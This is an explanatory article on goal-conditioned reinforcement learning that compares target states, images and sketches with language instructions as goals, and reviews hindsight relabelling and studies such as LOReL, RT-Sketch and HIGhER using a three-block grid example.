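# Target States and Language Instructions as Goals in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning

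## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and how can it be told its goal?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to pursue many goals. The agent receives its goal as an input each time it runs, so a delivery robot trained this way needs no retraining when the destination changes. A user can supply the goal in two main forms. A target state describes how the world should end up, either as a list of coordinates or as a picture. An instruction is a sentence, such as "put the red block next to the blue one". The choice affects what a user can ask for, and it may also affect which goals not seen in training the agent can handle.

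### From one goal to many

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a, which moves the environment to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to make the sum of rewards large. Usually, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. The value V(s) is the discounted sum the agent can expect from state s onwards.

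In this standard setting, the goal exists only in the reward function. If a designer rewards an agent for moving the red block, it learns to do that, and a user who wants something else must write a new reward and retrain it. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes the goal g as a second input, and the value function becomes V(s, g), the expected return from state s when the goal is g. The physics doesn't depend on the goal. A push moves a block equally far whatever the agent is trying to achieve, so experience gathered under one goal also carries information about others.

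Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm built on this fact. It estimates a quantity DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. The quantity is 0 when s already equals g. Otherwise it is 1 plus the smallest DG available in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. The policy simply takes the action with the lowest number. After each step the algorithm can update its estimates for every possible goal at once, including all the goals that the agent was not pursuing. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, reports that this version learned to reach changing goals with a tenth or so of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. (Q-learning, the standard method of the time, estimates the value of each action under one fixed reward.)

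Kaelbling's table of estimates needs one entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which makes it large even for a very small world. Suppose the world is a tabletop marked as a 3×3 grid, with a red, a blue and a green block that each fill one cell. The columns are a, b and c from left to right, and the rows are 1, 2 and 3 from the near edge. An action slides one block in one of four directions into an empty neighbouring cell, so there are twelve actions. The blocks can stand in 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 arrangements. If each arrangement can also be a goal, the table needs about three million entries. Worse, an entry keeps its starting value until some experience updates it.

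In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network V(s, g; θ) with weights θ. Because the network takes a description of the goal as input, it returns an estimate for any goal that can be described, including goals it wasn't trained on. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they treated eating each pellet as a separate goal, with the pellet's screen coordinates as g. A network fitted to the value functions of 29 pellets produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the maps learned directly for those five. Most later work starts from this design.

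### The target state

Suppose that the red block stands at c1, the blue at b2 and the green at c3, and that a user wants the red block just left of the blue one. As a target state, the goal could be

g = (red a2, blue b2, green c3),

or a photograph of the table in that arrangement. The red block gets there in three slides, through b1 and a1.

The simplest reward for such a goal is 1 when s = g and 0 otherwise. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses this reward and lets the agent collect the 1 only once. When the outcome of every action is certain, the best achievable value is then γ raised to the power of the temporal distance, the fewest steps from s to g. With γ = 0.9 and a goal three slides away, that is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The other common convention, used in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and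 colleagues, 2026), also favours the shortest route by giving a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal and 0 on reaching it.

Exact equality works on a grid, but a real block never lands on exactly the right spot, so the usual definition includes a tolerance ε. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of goal representations, defines the reward as 1 if D(φ(s), g) < ε and 0 otherwise, where φ extracts the features of the state that the goal specifies and D is a distance.

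The choice of φ matters because it determines which parts of a state the goal specifies. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, and the goal was three numbers giving the box's desired position. The arm's posture did not matter, so the goal covered a large set of states, all those with the box in the right place. A photograph comes closer to specifying a single state, but it omits whatever the camera cannot see. A robot's view of its current state has the same limitation. For this reason, *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) conditions the policy on a goal and an observation rather than the full state, which the agent cannot access.

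### The instruction

Andrychowicz and colleagues also gave a definition that covers both forms of goal. Every goal g corresponds to a test f_g that returns 1 if a state passes and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent's task is to reach any state that passes. If the goal is an exact target state, only that state passes. If the goal is the instruction ℓ = "put the red block just left of the blue block", 42 of the 504 arrangements pass, because the red and blue blocks can be placed this way in six positions on the grid and the green block can be in any of the seven remaining cells.

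Some ways of specifying a goal fall between a full target state and a sentence. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) pair a reference state with a list of the variables that must match it. If the arrangement above is the reference and only the red and blue positions are on the list, seven arrangements satisfy the goal. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes a goal as a set of elementary facts. One can drop some of these facts, or "lift" the goal by replacing named objects with variables. For example, 234 arrangements satisfy the lifted goal "Some block stands just left of another". The goals satisfied by 1, 7, 42 and 234 arrangements therefore differ in degree, and a sentence is one convenient way to name the larger sets.

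Some instructions can't be checked from the final state alone. Whether a robot has obeyed "move the green block one row away from you" depends on where the green block started. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, therefore define success as a function R(s₀, s, ℓ) of the start state, the current state and the instruction. They point out that several sentences can describe one task, and one sentence ("pick up the marker") can describe several. Their definition still excludes instructions about how to perform a task, such as closing a drawer slowly. Testing those requires the whole trajectory, because the start and current states don't record how fast the drawer was closed.

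In *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020) measured how large these sets can be in a scene similar to the grid. A simulated arm faces three coloured blocks, which it can also stack, and the scene is described by nine yes-or-no facts about which block is above or close to which. The arm can reach 35 configurations of these facts. For a start configuration and a sentence like "get red above green", an average of 16.7 of the 35 are acceptable outcomes.

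An agent that is given a sentence is not also given the set of states that satisfy it. The survey by Colas and colleagues defines a goal as a compact code that enters the policy, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. For a target state, the function takes almost no work to write if a program can compare two lists of coordinates, but comparing two photographs is harder. For a sentence, a person has to write the test or a model has to learn it. The policy receives only words turned into numbers, and training has to connect "red" and "left of" with things on the table, which researchers call grounding. A goal photograph needs much less grounding because it is in the same format as the robot's camera images.

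Target states and language instructions can be compared as goals if both agents are judged by the same test. An experimenter can choose a test such as "red just left of blue", give one agent the sentence and the other a picture that passes, and count each agent's successes. Some researchers conclude that the two forms should not be compared. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) argues that agents with state goals and agents with language goals "do not tackle the same problem", and that a fair comparison is hard. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) restricts its method to goals that someone can compare with states, and leaves out abstract ones unless they translate into something observable. The objection has force, because an agent told to match a full photograph has more to get right than one told to move a single block.

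### Goals without rewards

Much of the evidence comes from robots trained without rewards, through imitation learning, in which the agent learns from recorded demonstrations. The most common variant, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to assign high probability to the demonstrator's actions. The goal-conditioned version maximises the sum of log π(a_t | s_t, g) over the steps t of each recording. The policy takes the goal g as an input alongside the state s_t, as it does in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

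Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained a simulated robot to accept a goal as either an image or a sentence. One network encodes goal images and another encodes sentences, both into the same vector space, and a single policy takes the resulting vector as its goal. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) follow the same pattern on a larger scale. They start from a model pretrained on images and text, and map camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, fine-tune a VLA policy on demonstrations. They use the letter g both for the instruction in that policy and for the goal in their definition of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

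Imitation results therefore provide evidence about how well a policy uses each kind of goal input, including goals outside its training data. They provide little evidence about how easily an agent can learn to reach a goal by trial and error, because the demonstrator has already worked out how to reach it.

### Five ways for a goal to be new

A claim that one kind of goal "generalises better" is meaningless unless it is clear what was new at test time. At least five things can be new, and the grid has an example of each.

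| What is new | Training included | The test |
|---|---|---|
| The start–goal pair | Arrangement A as a start and arrangement B as a goal, but never together | Get from A to B |
| The arrangement of known objects | Goals with the green block in rows 1 and 2 | A goal with the green block in row 3 |
| The combination of known words | "Put red left of blue" and "put green behind red" | "Put green left of blue" |
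| The object or word itself | The three blocks and their colour names | A yellow block, or the word "crimson" |
| The sequence of known steps | Single instructions | "Put red left of blue, then green behind red" |

Schaul and colleagues tested the first two separately, and the results depended heavily on which goals they withheld from training. When they trained on a random half of all goal states in a small one-room world, the network reached a useful level of performance on the other half. When they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested in the fourth, the policy scored 24%, where random movement scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%.

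*ACTRCE* (2019) shows the difference between the third and fourth rows. Its language-based agents could follow instructions absent from training, but for instructions containing unseen words, the agent used a sentence encoder pretrained on other text. A control agent that received each instruction as an arbitrary code instead of words could not generalise to new goals. Lynch and Sermanet similarly use a pretrained language model to handle unfamiliar synonyms. They also require their robot to carry out subtasks in any order, which belongs in the last row.

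Published evaluations rarely test the same set of these distinctions. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) list 22 ways in which a robot's task can differ from a familiar one, from a moved camera to a changed verb, and check which of them earlier work examined. In their comparison, FactorWorld covers changes in appearance, position and shape, while VLABench covers mostly changes in the instruction. The two benchmarks have no category in common, so a policy could do well on one and badly on the other. The list is still incomplete for the present purpose because it excludes the reordering of subtasks.

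When one experiment uses both goal forms, the same test can be new in different ways for the two agents. If the experimenter withholds the sentence "put green left of blue" from training, the agent trained on sentences faces an unfamiliar combination of words in the test. But an agent trained on target states from all over the grid has very probably aimed for arrangements with green left of blue many times already, so the start may be the only new part of the test.

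## What can a target state express that a sentence cannot, and the reverse?

A target state specifies every detail of the outcome, whether or not the user cares about it, while a sentence leaves most details open, including some that matter to the user. On the three-block grid, we can count how many details each kind of goal specifies.

### Counting acceptable outcomes

Suppose the red block is at b3, the blue at b1 and the green at b2, and the user wants the red block in a column left of the blue one. Of the 504 possible arrangements, 189 satisfy this. The red and blue blocks can occupy columns a and b, a and c, or b and c, and each block can be in any of three rows, which gives 3 × 9 = 27 placements. For each placement, the green block can be in any of the seven remaining cells. A single slide, such as moving red from b3 to a3, can reach an acceptable arrangement.

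Suppose the user can't give an instruction and instead supplies an old photograph, in which red is at a3, blue at b1 and green at c1. The photograph shows an acceptable outcome, but matching it also requires moving the green block, which takes two more slides. An agent that moves the red block and stops gets no reward, although the user would be satisfied. The photograph is over-specified, because it fixes details that the task doesn't require. Over-specification creates extra work and makes trial and error harder, since an exploring agent is far less likely to reach one particular arrangement by chance than any one of the 189 acceptable ones.

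The goal sets of Vélez García and colleagues partly solve this problem. If only the positions of the red and blue blocks must match, the green block can stay where it is. But each goal still specifies particular cells for red and blue, so it would take 27 such goals to cover every arrangement the sentence allows.

The sentence has the opposite problem. Most people who say "put the red block left of the blue one" would be annoyed if the robot also moved the green block. If the sentence also implies "leave green where it is", only 21 outcomes remain, because six of the 27 placements of red and blue need the centre cell, which green occupies. Arguably it implies that the blue block stays too, which leaves three outcomes, with red anywhere in column a. If "left of" means right beside, in the same row, red must go at a1. The same words can therefore allow 189 arrangements or only one, as a full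 target state does, depending on the listener's assumptions. An under-specified sentence leaves open a detail that matters, and it causes trouble when the listener's assumptions don't supply that detail.

### What people leave unsaid

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave for the listener to infer. They showed 50 participants videos of 15 manipulation tasks and asked for the instruction each would give to another person. They then split every task into single manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked which of these parts people mentioned. People mentioned 95% of the parts for tasks with one manipulation and 74% for tasks with three or more, where they named only 27% directly, without relying on the listener to look at the scene. Instructions grew only from 9.1 to 15.8 words because people switched to summaries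 such as "put all the yellow objects in the left bin".

Xu and Wu also tested how such omissions affect π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 120 simulated tasks. When the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination, π0.5 succeeded in 38.0% of attempts. Rewording the command as a desired outcome ("the banana should be in the bowl") lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, so a sentence that describes a target state worked almost as well as an order. Stating only a purpose, such as wanting to clear the table, lowered it by 15.2 points. Leaving out the object and destination lowered it by 11.1 points, whereas describing them in a way that required a look at the scene ("the yellow fruit") lowered it by only 2.8. π0.5 still succeeded in 18.8% of attempts when the instruction conveyed an intent but specified no action, object or destination, probably because the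 task is fairly often clear from the scene.

Xu and Wu's measurement does not cover the green block, because they scored what people said about the objects that should move, and the convention in the grid example is to leave the green block where it is. A policy that imitates demonstrations may learn this convention without explicit instruction, since demonstrators rarely move objects for no reason. An agent that learns by trial and error from the literal test "red left of blue" has no demonstrations to learn it from, and nothing in its reward discourages it from pushing the green block aside.

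### Goals that no single final state captures

Some instructions cannot be expressed as a single target state, and a few cannot be expressed even as a test that accepts many final states. The mildest case is an example from Nair and colleagues, grasping any marker from a desk that holds several. A goal image can show only one of the markers in the gripper, but a test on the final state can accept any of them.

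"Keep moving right" has no final state. A picture of the robot further to the right stops being a useful target once the robot gets there, and a test of the final state alone has the same limitation. A test that compares the final state with the start state avoids this by checking whether the robot is further right than it was. If the start state is updated before each new stretch of movement, the instruction continues to apply indefinitely. The same kind of test can enforce "leave green where it is".

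Comparing start and end states isn't enough for "close the drawer slowly", and it also fails for some more ordinary instructions. When Nair and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe recordings of a real robot, "open and close the drawer" was among the most common descriptions. If the drawer starts shut, the start and end images are the same as if the robot had done nothing, except for the position of the arm. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task, describes a related difficulty. A robot picking and placing several objects looks much the same during its first pick as during its second, so a model without memory may confuse the two stages.

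Even a full recording cannot express some tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses the task "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether an agent complies depends on what it could do next, as well as on what it has done. On the grid, every slide can be undone, so the agent complies whatever it does. If the table had an open edge, sliding a block off it could break the rule, but a video of blocks in the middle of the table would not show whether the edge was open. A designer could write an ordinary reward for any one environment by working out every state from which the agent can return, but no single ordinary reward function expresses the task in all environments.

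Some tasks are easy to put into words but impossible to express as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. Suppose a designer accepts any policy except the one that uses the second action in both states. If a reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and optimal, the second action must be as good as the first in both states, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. The designer can avoid this problem here by letting the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats the forbidden one. But Abel and colleagues found inexpressible cases for each type of task they studied, whether the designer specifies acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.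 An agent instructed to do one of these inexpressible tasks needs a richer training signal than a Markov reward.

### Goals that words capture poorly

On the grid, a speaker can name any single arrangement by listing three cells, so a sentence can express everything a target state can. Real objects have continuous positions and shapes, which a target state can sometimes specify more easily than a sentence can. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of setting a table. "Put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" leaves the layout open, and a speaker who cares about the layout ends up giving distances in centimetres. A folded shirt is even harder to describe. "Fold the shirt neatly" covers many shapes, and an exact description would have to give the line of every crease, while a photograph of a well-folded shirt shows the result.

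Language also leaves open the angle at which a part has to enter a hole, according to *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take instructions. An instruction can leave out details about how to reach the goal, too. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, which is one reason *π0.7* (2026) adds generated subgoal images to its instructions.

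Pictures also have drawbacks as goals. To photograph a folded shirt, someone has to fold one first. The photograph also fixes the shirt's colour and its place on the table, and it can't show whether a sleeve is bunched up underneath. Zhang and colleagues add that visual goals can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint, differences between robots' bodies, the appearance of objects and the layout of the scene. Coordinates avoid most of these problems when the goal is an exact position and the robot can measure it, but such measurements are often unavailable outside simulators and specially equipped workspaces.

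### LOReL: a learned test against a goal image

Nair and colleagues compared the two forms of goal in 2021, in a simulation of a robot arm facing a drawer, a tap and two mugs. Their method, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), can use recordings of whatever a robot happened to do. They let the arm move at random for 50,000 episodes of 20 steps each. A program then compared the objects' positions at the start and end of each episode and wrote a description, such as "move the black mug left". If several objects had moved, it joined their descriptions with "and".

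They used these descriptions to train the test R(s₀, s, ℓ), a classifier that estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the change between two images fulfils the sentence. Each positive example combined an episode's first and last images with its description. On the real robot, where data were scarcer, they also made positive examples by pairing any image from the first quarter of an episode with any from the last quarter.

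Some negative examples pair a sentence with images from an episode that has a different description. Others swap an episode's start and end images, so that a drawer going from open to shut counts as a failure to "open the drawer". Both methods produce some wrong labels, because two different sentences can describe the same change, and swapped images can still match a sentence like "open and close the drawer". In simulation, removing the mismatched pairs lowered average success from 56% to 27%, while removing the swapped pairs lowered it by only one percentage point. On the real robot, with just 1,600 usable episodes, removing the swapped pairs lowered success from 66% to 36%.

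The classifier only scores outcomes, so to choose actions, Nair and colleagues trained a second network on the same recordings to predict the images that would follow a series of actions. In the simulation, a planner draws 200 random sequences of 20 actions, predicts the final image for each and scores it with R. It keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences that resemble them, and after three such rounds carries out the best sequence. The goal therefore enters through the score, and no policy network takes it as an input.

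The six test tasks were opening the drawer, closing it, turning the tap left, turning it right, moving the black mug right and moving the white mug down. An attempt succeeded if the object moved at least 2 cm in the correct direction at any point, or if the tap turned at least 18 degrees. For the comparison with goal images, Nair and colleagues kept the planner and the prediction network and changed only the score. The planner received a picture with the object already in an acceptable place and looked for actions whose predicted final image resembled it. One version measured resemblance pixel by pixel, and another used LPIPS, a measure designed to track how similar two images look to people.

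With the pixel score, the robot did about as well as with random actions. LPIPS helped, but success was still around 30% below LOReL's. Nair and colleagues observed that the agent tried to match the arm position in the goal image instead of interacting with the objects. They attribute this to the goal image over-specifying the task. The image did show an arm position that was not part of the task, and an arm takes up more of the picture than the strip uncovered when a mug moves 2 cm.

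However, much of the fault seems to lie in the distance measure. Switching from pixel distance to LPIPS improved the results with the same goal images. Neither measure was trained on the robot's recordings, whereas R was trained on 50,000 episodes whose descriptions mention objects but never the arm. A fairer comparison would use a distance learned from the same recordings. Zhang and colleagues describe one such method, VIP, which learns to represent images so that the distance between two of them reflects how reachable one is from the other. Such a distance could give enough weight to the mug. It still could not determine from a single image whether the user cares about the arm, so that part of the problem does come from the goal image.

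The other baselines also suggest that the sentence alone does not explain LOReL's advantage. A policy that copied the recorded actions, with the sentence as its goal, finished more than 25% behind LOReL, roughly level with the LPIPS version. This isn't surprising, since the recorded actions were random. Q-learning with sentences barely learned. LOReL's advantage came from combining a sentence with a learned test and a planner, and the experiment has no goal-image agent with an equally well-trained test.

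LOReL handled rephrased instructions well. Its success rate fell from 56% to 46% with rewordings from nine volunteers, such as "spin nozzle left" for turning the tap. Without a pretrained language model, when the classifier had to learn language from the robot data alone, the rewordings lowered the success rate from 40% to 21%.

### RT-Sketch: a picture with less in it

Sundaresan and colleagues ran a closer comparison by conditioning a policy directly on each form of goal. They used behavioural cloning on about 80,000 demonstrations from a real robot and compared three policies with similar architectures. RT-1, an existing policy, takes a sentence. RT-Goal-Image takes a photograph of the desired scene, and RT-Sketch takes a drawing of it. A sketch is a target state with most of the detail removed. It needs only the outlines of the table, the drawers and the relevant objects. Because drawing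 80,000 sketches by hand was impractical, the researchers drew 500 and trained a network to convert the last frame of each demonstration into a line drawing.

The experiments covered six skills on a countertop with drawers, with 15 scenes per skill. Pixel error was the distance in pixels between where the objects ended up and where they stood in a reference photograph. Excessive retrying meant that the robot kept readjusting a scene it should have left alone. Sixty-two people also watched videos and rated how well the robot had met the goal. The table gives the pixel error and, after the slash, the share of runs with excessive retrying.

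| Test | Sentence | Sketch | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 / 0% | 3.49 / 6% | 3.89 / 33% |
| Stand a can or bottle upright | 7.84 / 6% | 5.08 / 0% | 4.18 / 27% |
| Move near, with 5–9 extra objects | – | 4.78 / 13% | 7.95 / 67% |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar wording | 8.03 / 40% | 4.45 / 13% | – |

In ordinary scenes, the three policies received similar ratings, except when the task was to stand something upright. On that task, both picture-driven policies tended to put the can in the right place without turning it, while the sentence-driven policy turned the can but left it in the wrong place. The sentence-driven policy's large pixel error is hardly a failure, since "place can upright" doesn't specify a location. The picture-driven policies had a goal that showed an upright can but didn't use that information, because a target state can show a detail without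 indicating to the agent that it matters.

Extra objects on the counter hurt the goal-image policy badly. It often picked up the wrong object, put it down and started again. The sketch omitted the clutter, and the sketch-driven policy mostly ignored it. People rated the sketch-driven policy's results about 1.5 times as high as the goal-image policy's for doing the right task and 1.63 times as high for placing things correctly. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because the researchers added the clutter to scenes from an existing catalogue. The goal photographs may not have shown it, which would have made an exact match impossible.

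When the wording was ambiguous, the sketch-driven policy had little more than half the error of the sentence-driven one, and its ratings were 2.4 to 2.8 times as high. But the 15 scenes mix two different problems. "Move apple near orange" is ambiguous when there are several oranges, which is a limit on what the sentence expresses. "Move left apple near orange" would be clear enough to a person, but RT-1 performed poorly on it because its training instructions hadn't included such qualifiers. That problem is a limit on what this policy had learned.

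Sketches can also be imprecise. On the "move near" skill, the error was 3.49 pixels with drawings traced over a photograph of the scene and 7.21 with freehand drawings, though the freehand figure comes from only five trials. RT-1 had an error of 5.43 when given a sentence. A rough drawing's vagueness can be useful. In one scene, the outline of a fruit could stand for any of several fruits on the counter, much as the word "fruit" would.

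### Which form suits which task

The two surveys broadly agree with these examples. Yao and colleagues recommend language for what to do, including prohibitions, preferences and conditions, and images or videos for how exactly to do it. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that pictures reduce ambiguity about physical details. However, they think language leaves out more of what counts as progress in long tasks, where Yao and colleagues value it for laying out steps and alternatives. Both views can be right, because words can organise a long task well, but Xu and Wu's participants left more and more of that organisation unsaid as tasks grew.

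The surveys' recommendations are judgements based on many separate papers. The table uses them for the tasks they cover. Its rows on "open and close the drawer" and on being able to return are based on the arguments above.

| Task | Example | Form that suits it | What a test of success must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position or angle | Two gears in alignment | Coordinates or goal image | End state |
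| Shape that is hard to name | A well-folded shirt | Goal image | End state |
| Relation between some of the objects | "Put red left of blue" | Instruction | End state |
| Any object of a kind | "Pick up any marker" | Instruction | End state |
| Change relative to the start | "Keep moving right" | Instruction | Start and end states |
| Action that undoes itself | "Open and close the drawer" | Instruction | Whole trajectory |
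| Manner of moving | "Close the drawer slowly" | Instruction, or a video if exact timing matters | Whole trajectory |
| Prohibition | "Stay away from the yellow bottle" | Instruction | Whole trajectory |
| Conditional action | "If the drawer is stuck, pull harder" | Instruction | Whole trajectory |
| Movement that is hard to describe | The hand movements for folding cloth | Video demonstration | Whole trajectory |
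| Keeping a way back | "Always be able to return to the start" | Instruction | Trajectory and the environment's dynamics |

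## Where does the training data come from, and can one kind of goal help the other?

A goal-conditioned agent learns from examples of behaviour that reached many different goals. Any recording of a robot supplies such examples for target states, because any state the robot reached can be treated as a goal. For language goals, a person or program must first label the recording with instructions. Researchers have automated this labelling, and have also trained one policy on both kinds of goal so that it can learn from a large stock of unlabelled recordings and a small number of labelled ones.

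### Turning failures into successes

An untrained agent rarely reaches its goal, so if only success earns a reward, it has almost nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit per step and gets a reward of −1 until the row matches a target pattern. Forty bits can form about a trillion patterns, so an exploring agent will almost never see any other reward. In their experiment, a standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits.

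Their method, hindsight experience replay (HER), changes the goal after the episode is over:

1. The agent receives a goal g and acts for one episode.
2. The algorithm stores every step in a memory, together with g and the reward.
3. It picks another goal g′ that the episode did achieve, such as the final state.
4. It stores the same steps again with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
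5. It trains on random samples from the memory, which now contains successes.

Suppose the blocks on the grid start at red c1, blue b2 and green c3, and the goal is (red a2, blue b2, green c3). The agent slides red to b1, then to a1, and then slides blue to b3. It misses the goal and receives −1 for each slide. If the goal is relabelled as g′ = (red a1, blue b3, green c3), where the blocks ended up, the same three slides earn −1, −1 and 0. The relabelled copy is accurate, since an agent given g′ as its goal should make exactly these moves.

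With HER, the Q-learning agent solved rows of up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, hit a puck across a slippery table, or lift a box to a point in the air. Their standard algorithm learned none of the three tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all of them with it. Relabelling helped even when every episode had the same goal. The best choice of g′ was four or eight states from later in the same episode, and states from unrelated episodes worked worst. With more than eight relabelled copies, the original goals became too rare in the memory.

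A 50-step trajectory contains 51 states. The first can be paired with 50 later ones, the second with 49, and so on, which makes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 pairs of an earlier and a later state. Each pair is a correct training example, because the recorded actions did lead from one state to the other, though perhaps not by the shortest route. The pairs overlap so much that they provide far less information than 1,275 separate recordings would, but they require no extra recording or annotation. The robot that Lynch and Sermanet used runs at 30 steps per second, so 50 steps last under two seconds, and an annotator who watches them may supply one sentence.

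HER requires an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing a different goal. It also requires a function m(s) that takes a state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. For full target states, m returns the state itself, and for the box-pushing robot it returns the box's position. For instructions, m is harder to write.

### How much should a relabelled goal include?

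Some goals fall between a full state and a sentence. A program can still work out m for them, but it has to choose how much of the outcome to include in the goal. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner compare three ways of relabelling goals that are sets of elementary facts. Suppose the goal is a tower with block 1 on block 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 4, but the episode ends with 2 on 3 and, elsewhere on the table, 5 on 6 and 6 on 7.

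- Full-state relabelling makes every fact about every block the new goal.
- Subset relabelling keeps the largest part of the original goal that came true, here "2 on 3".
- Lifted relabelling replaces the names with variables and looks for the largest part of the pattern that any blocks satisfy. It finds "X on Y, Y on Z", and the new goal is "5 on 6, 6 on 7".

They trained agents by reinforcement learning on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. In the block-stacking domain, for example, training problems had 2 to 14 blocks and test problems had 20 to 50. For each method and domain, they trained ten models and kept the one that did best on a separate set of problems. The table gives the number of test problems solved out of 100 for some domains.

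| Task | Full state | Subset | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks in a given order | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry passengers by lift, without the largest training problems | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Visit every cell of a grid | 49 | 88 | 100 |
| Collect rewards on a grid | 0 | 72 | 58 |
| Make and serve children's snacks | 59 | 100 | 56 |
| Deliver packages to one place | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| All 1,500 test problems | 51.0% | 82.4% | 78.6% |

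LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 80.8% of the same problems. Full-state relabelling did so much worse probably because a goal that fixes every block is often harder to reach than the original one, and because the agent trains on complete descriptions but is tested on goals that list only a few facts. With subset and lifted relabelling, the relabelled goals grew during training, giving the agent a curriculum that nobody had designed. In the stacking domain, the lifted goals shrank while the agent learned to take towers apart, then grew as it learned the actual task.

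A relabelled goal can also be too close to the original. In a maze, the goal is only to reach one particular cell, so it has no smaller part to use as a new goal. Subset relabelling therefore produced no new goals in 120 hours of training, whereas lifted relabelling substituted the cell the agent had reached and led to a policy that solved every test maze. A relabelled goal should therefore omit what the user's goals omit, and it should allow other objects or places when the agent cannot reach the named ones. In a hiking domain, all three forms of relabelling scored 0 because random exploration almost never produced anything worth relabelling.

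The snack domain has a different problem. Some of the children can't eat gluten, and an agent that uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early can no longer serve them all. But it has already served some children, so relabelling correctly marks the episode as a success at a smaller goal, and the agent learns a bad habit from it. Ståhlberg and Geffner point out that the agent gets no training data on how to avoid such dead ends, and they attribute the good scores in this domain to picking the best of ten models.

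### Who writes the sentence?

A short sentence about a few objects leaves out most of the scene, much like the subset and lifted goals, so instructions should make good relabelled goals. But a camera image does not come with a list of facts, so a person or program has to describe what the robot did. In a simulator, a program with access to the objects' positions can write the description, as in LOReL. ACTRCE used a teacher that described what the agent had achieved, and Lynch and Sermanet paid people to watch videos and describe them.

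*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) used the agent's own successes to train a network to write the descriptions. Whenever the agent fulfils its instruction, the instruction and the final state form a correctly labelled pair. The network learns from these pairs to write an instruction for any final state, and it then relabels the failures. The agent was told to fetch a particular object, such as a tiny light blue ball, in a simulated room with ten objects that differed in type, colour, shade and size. It received a reward only for picking up a matching object.

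The describer went into use after 1,000 successes, when it got fewer than one sentence in five completely right. Even so, its descriptions helped the agent succeed more often, and those successes in turn improved the describer, until its accuracy reached 78%. Without relabelling, the agent still succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With the learned describer, it did nearly as well as an agent with a perfect describer, which quickly reached 40%.

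However, the agent needs those first successes, whereas HER with target states can start without any. The describer also cannot produce a prohibition such as "do not pick the red ball" or a choice between two objects. A single final state satisfies many such instructions and does not show which one a person would have given.

A pretrained vision-language model, which takes images or video and writes text, removes the need for early successes. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to relabel failures while a VLA learns by trial and error. The method builds on GRPO, an algorithm that has the robot attempt one instruction several times (eight in the paper's simulations) and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, none scores above the average and the robot learns nothing.

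The method uses a vision-language model to write a new instruction that fits a failed attempt. For example, if a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl. The model then judges all eight attempts against that same instruction, which restores a difference between better and worse attempts. On simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the demonstrations, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. On a real robot, success at the green-container task rose from zero to 56% after 160 attempts with relabelling, and to 22% with GRPO alone.

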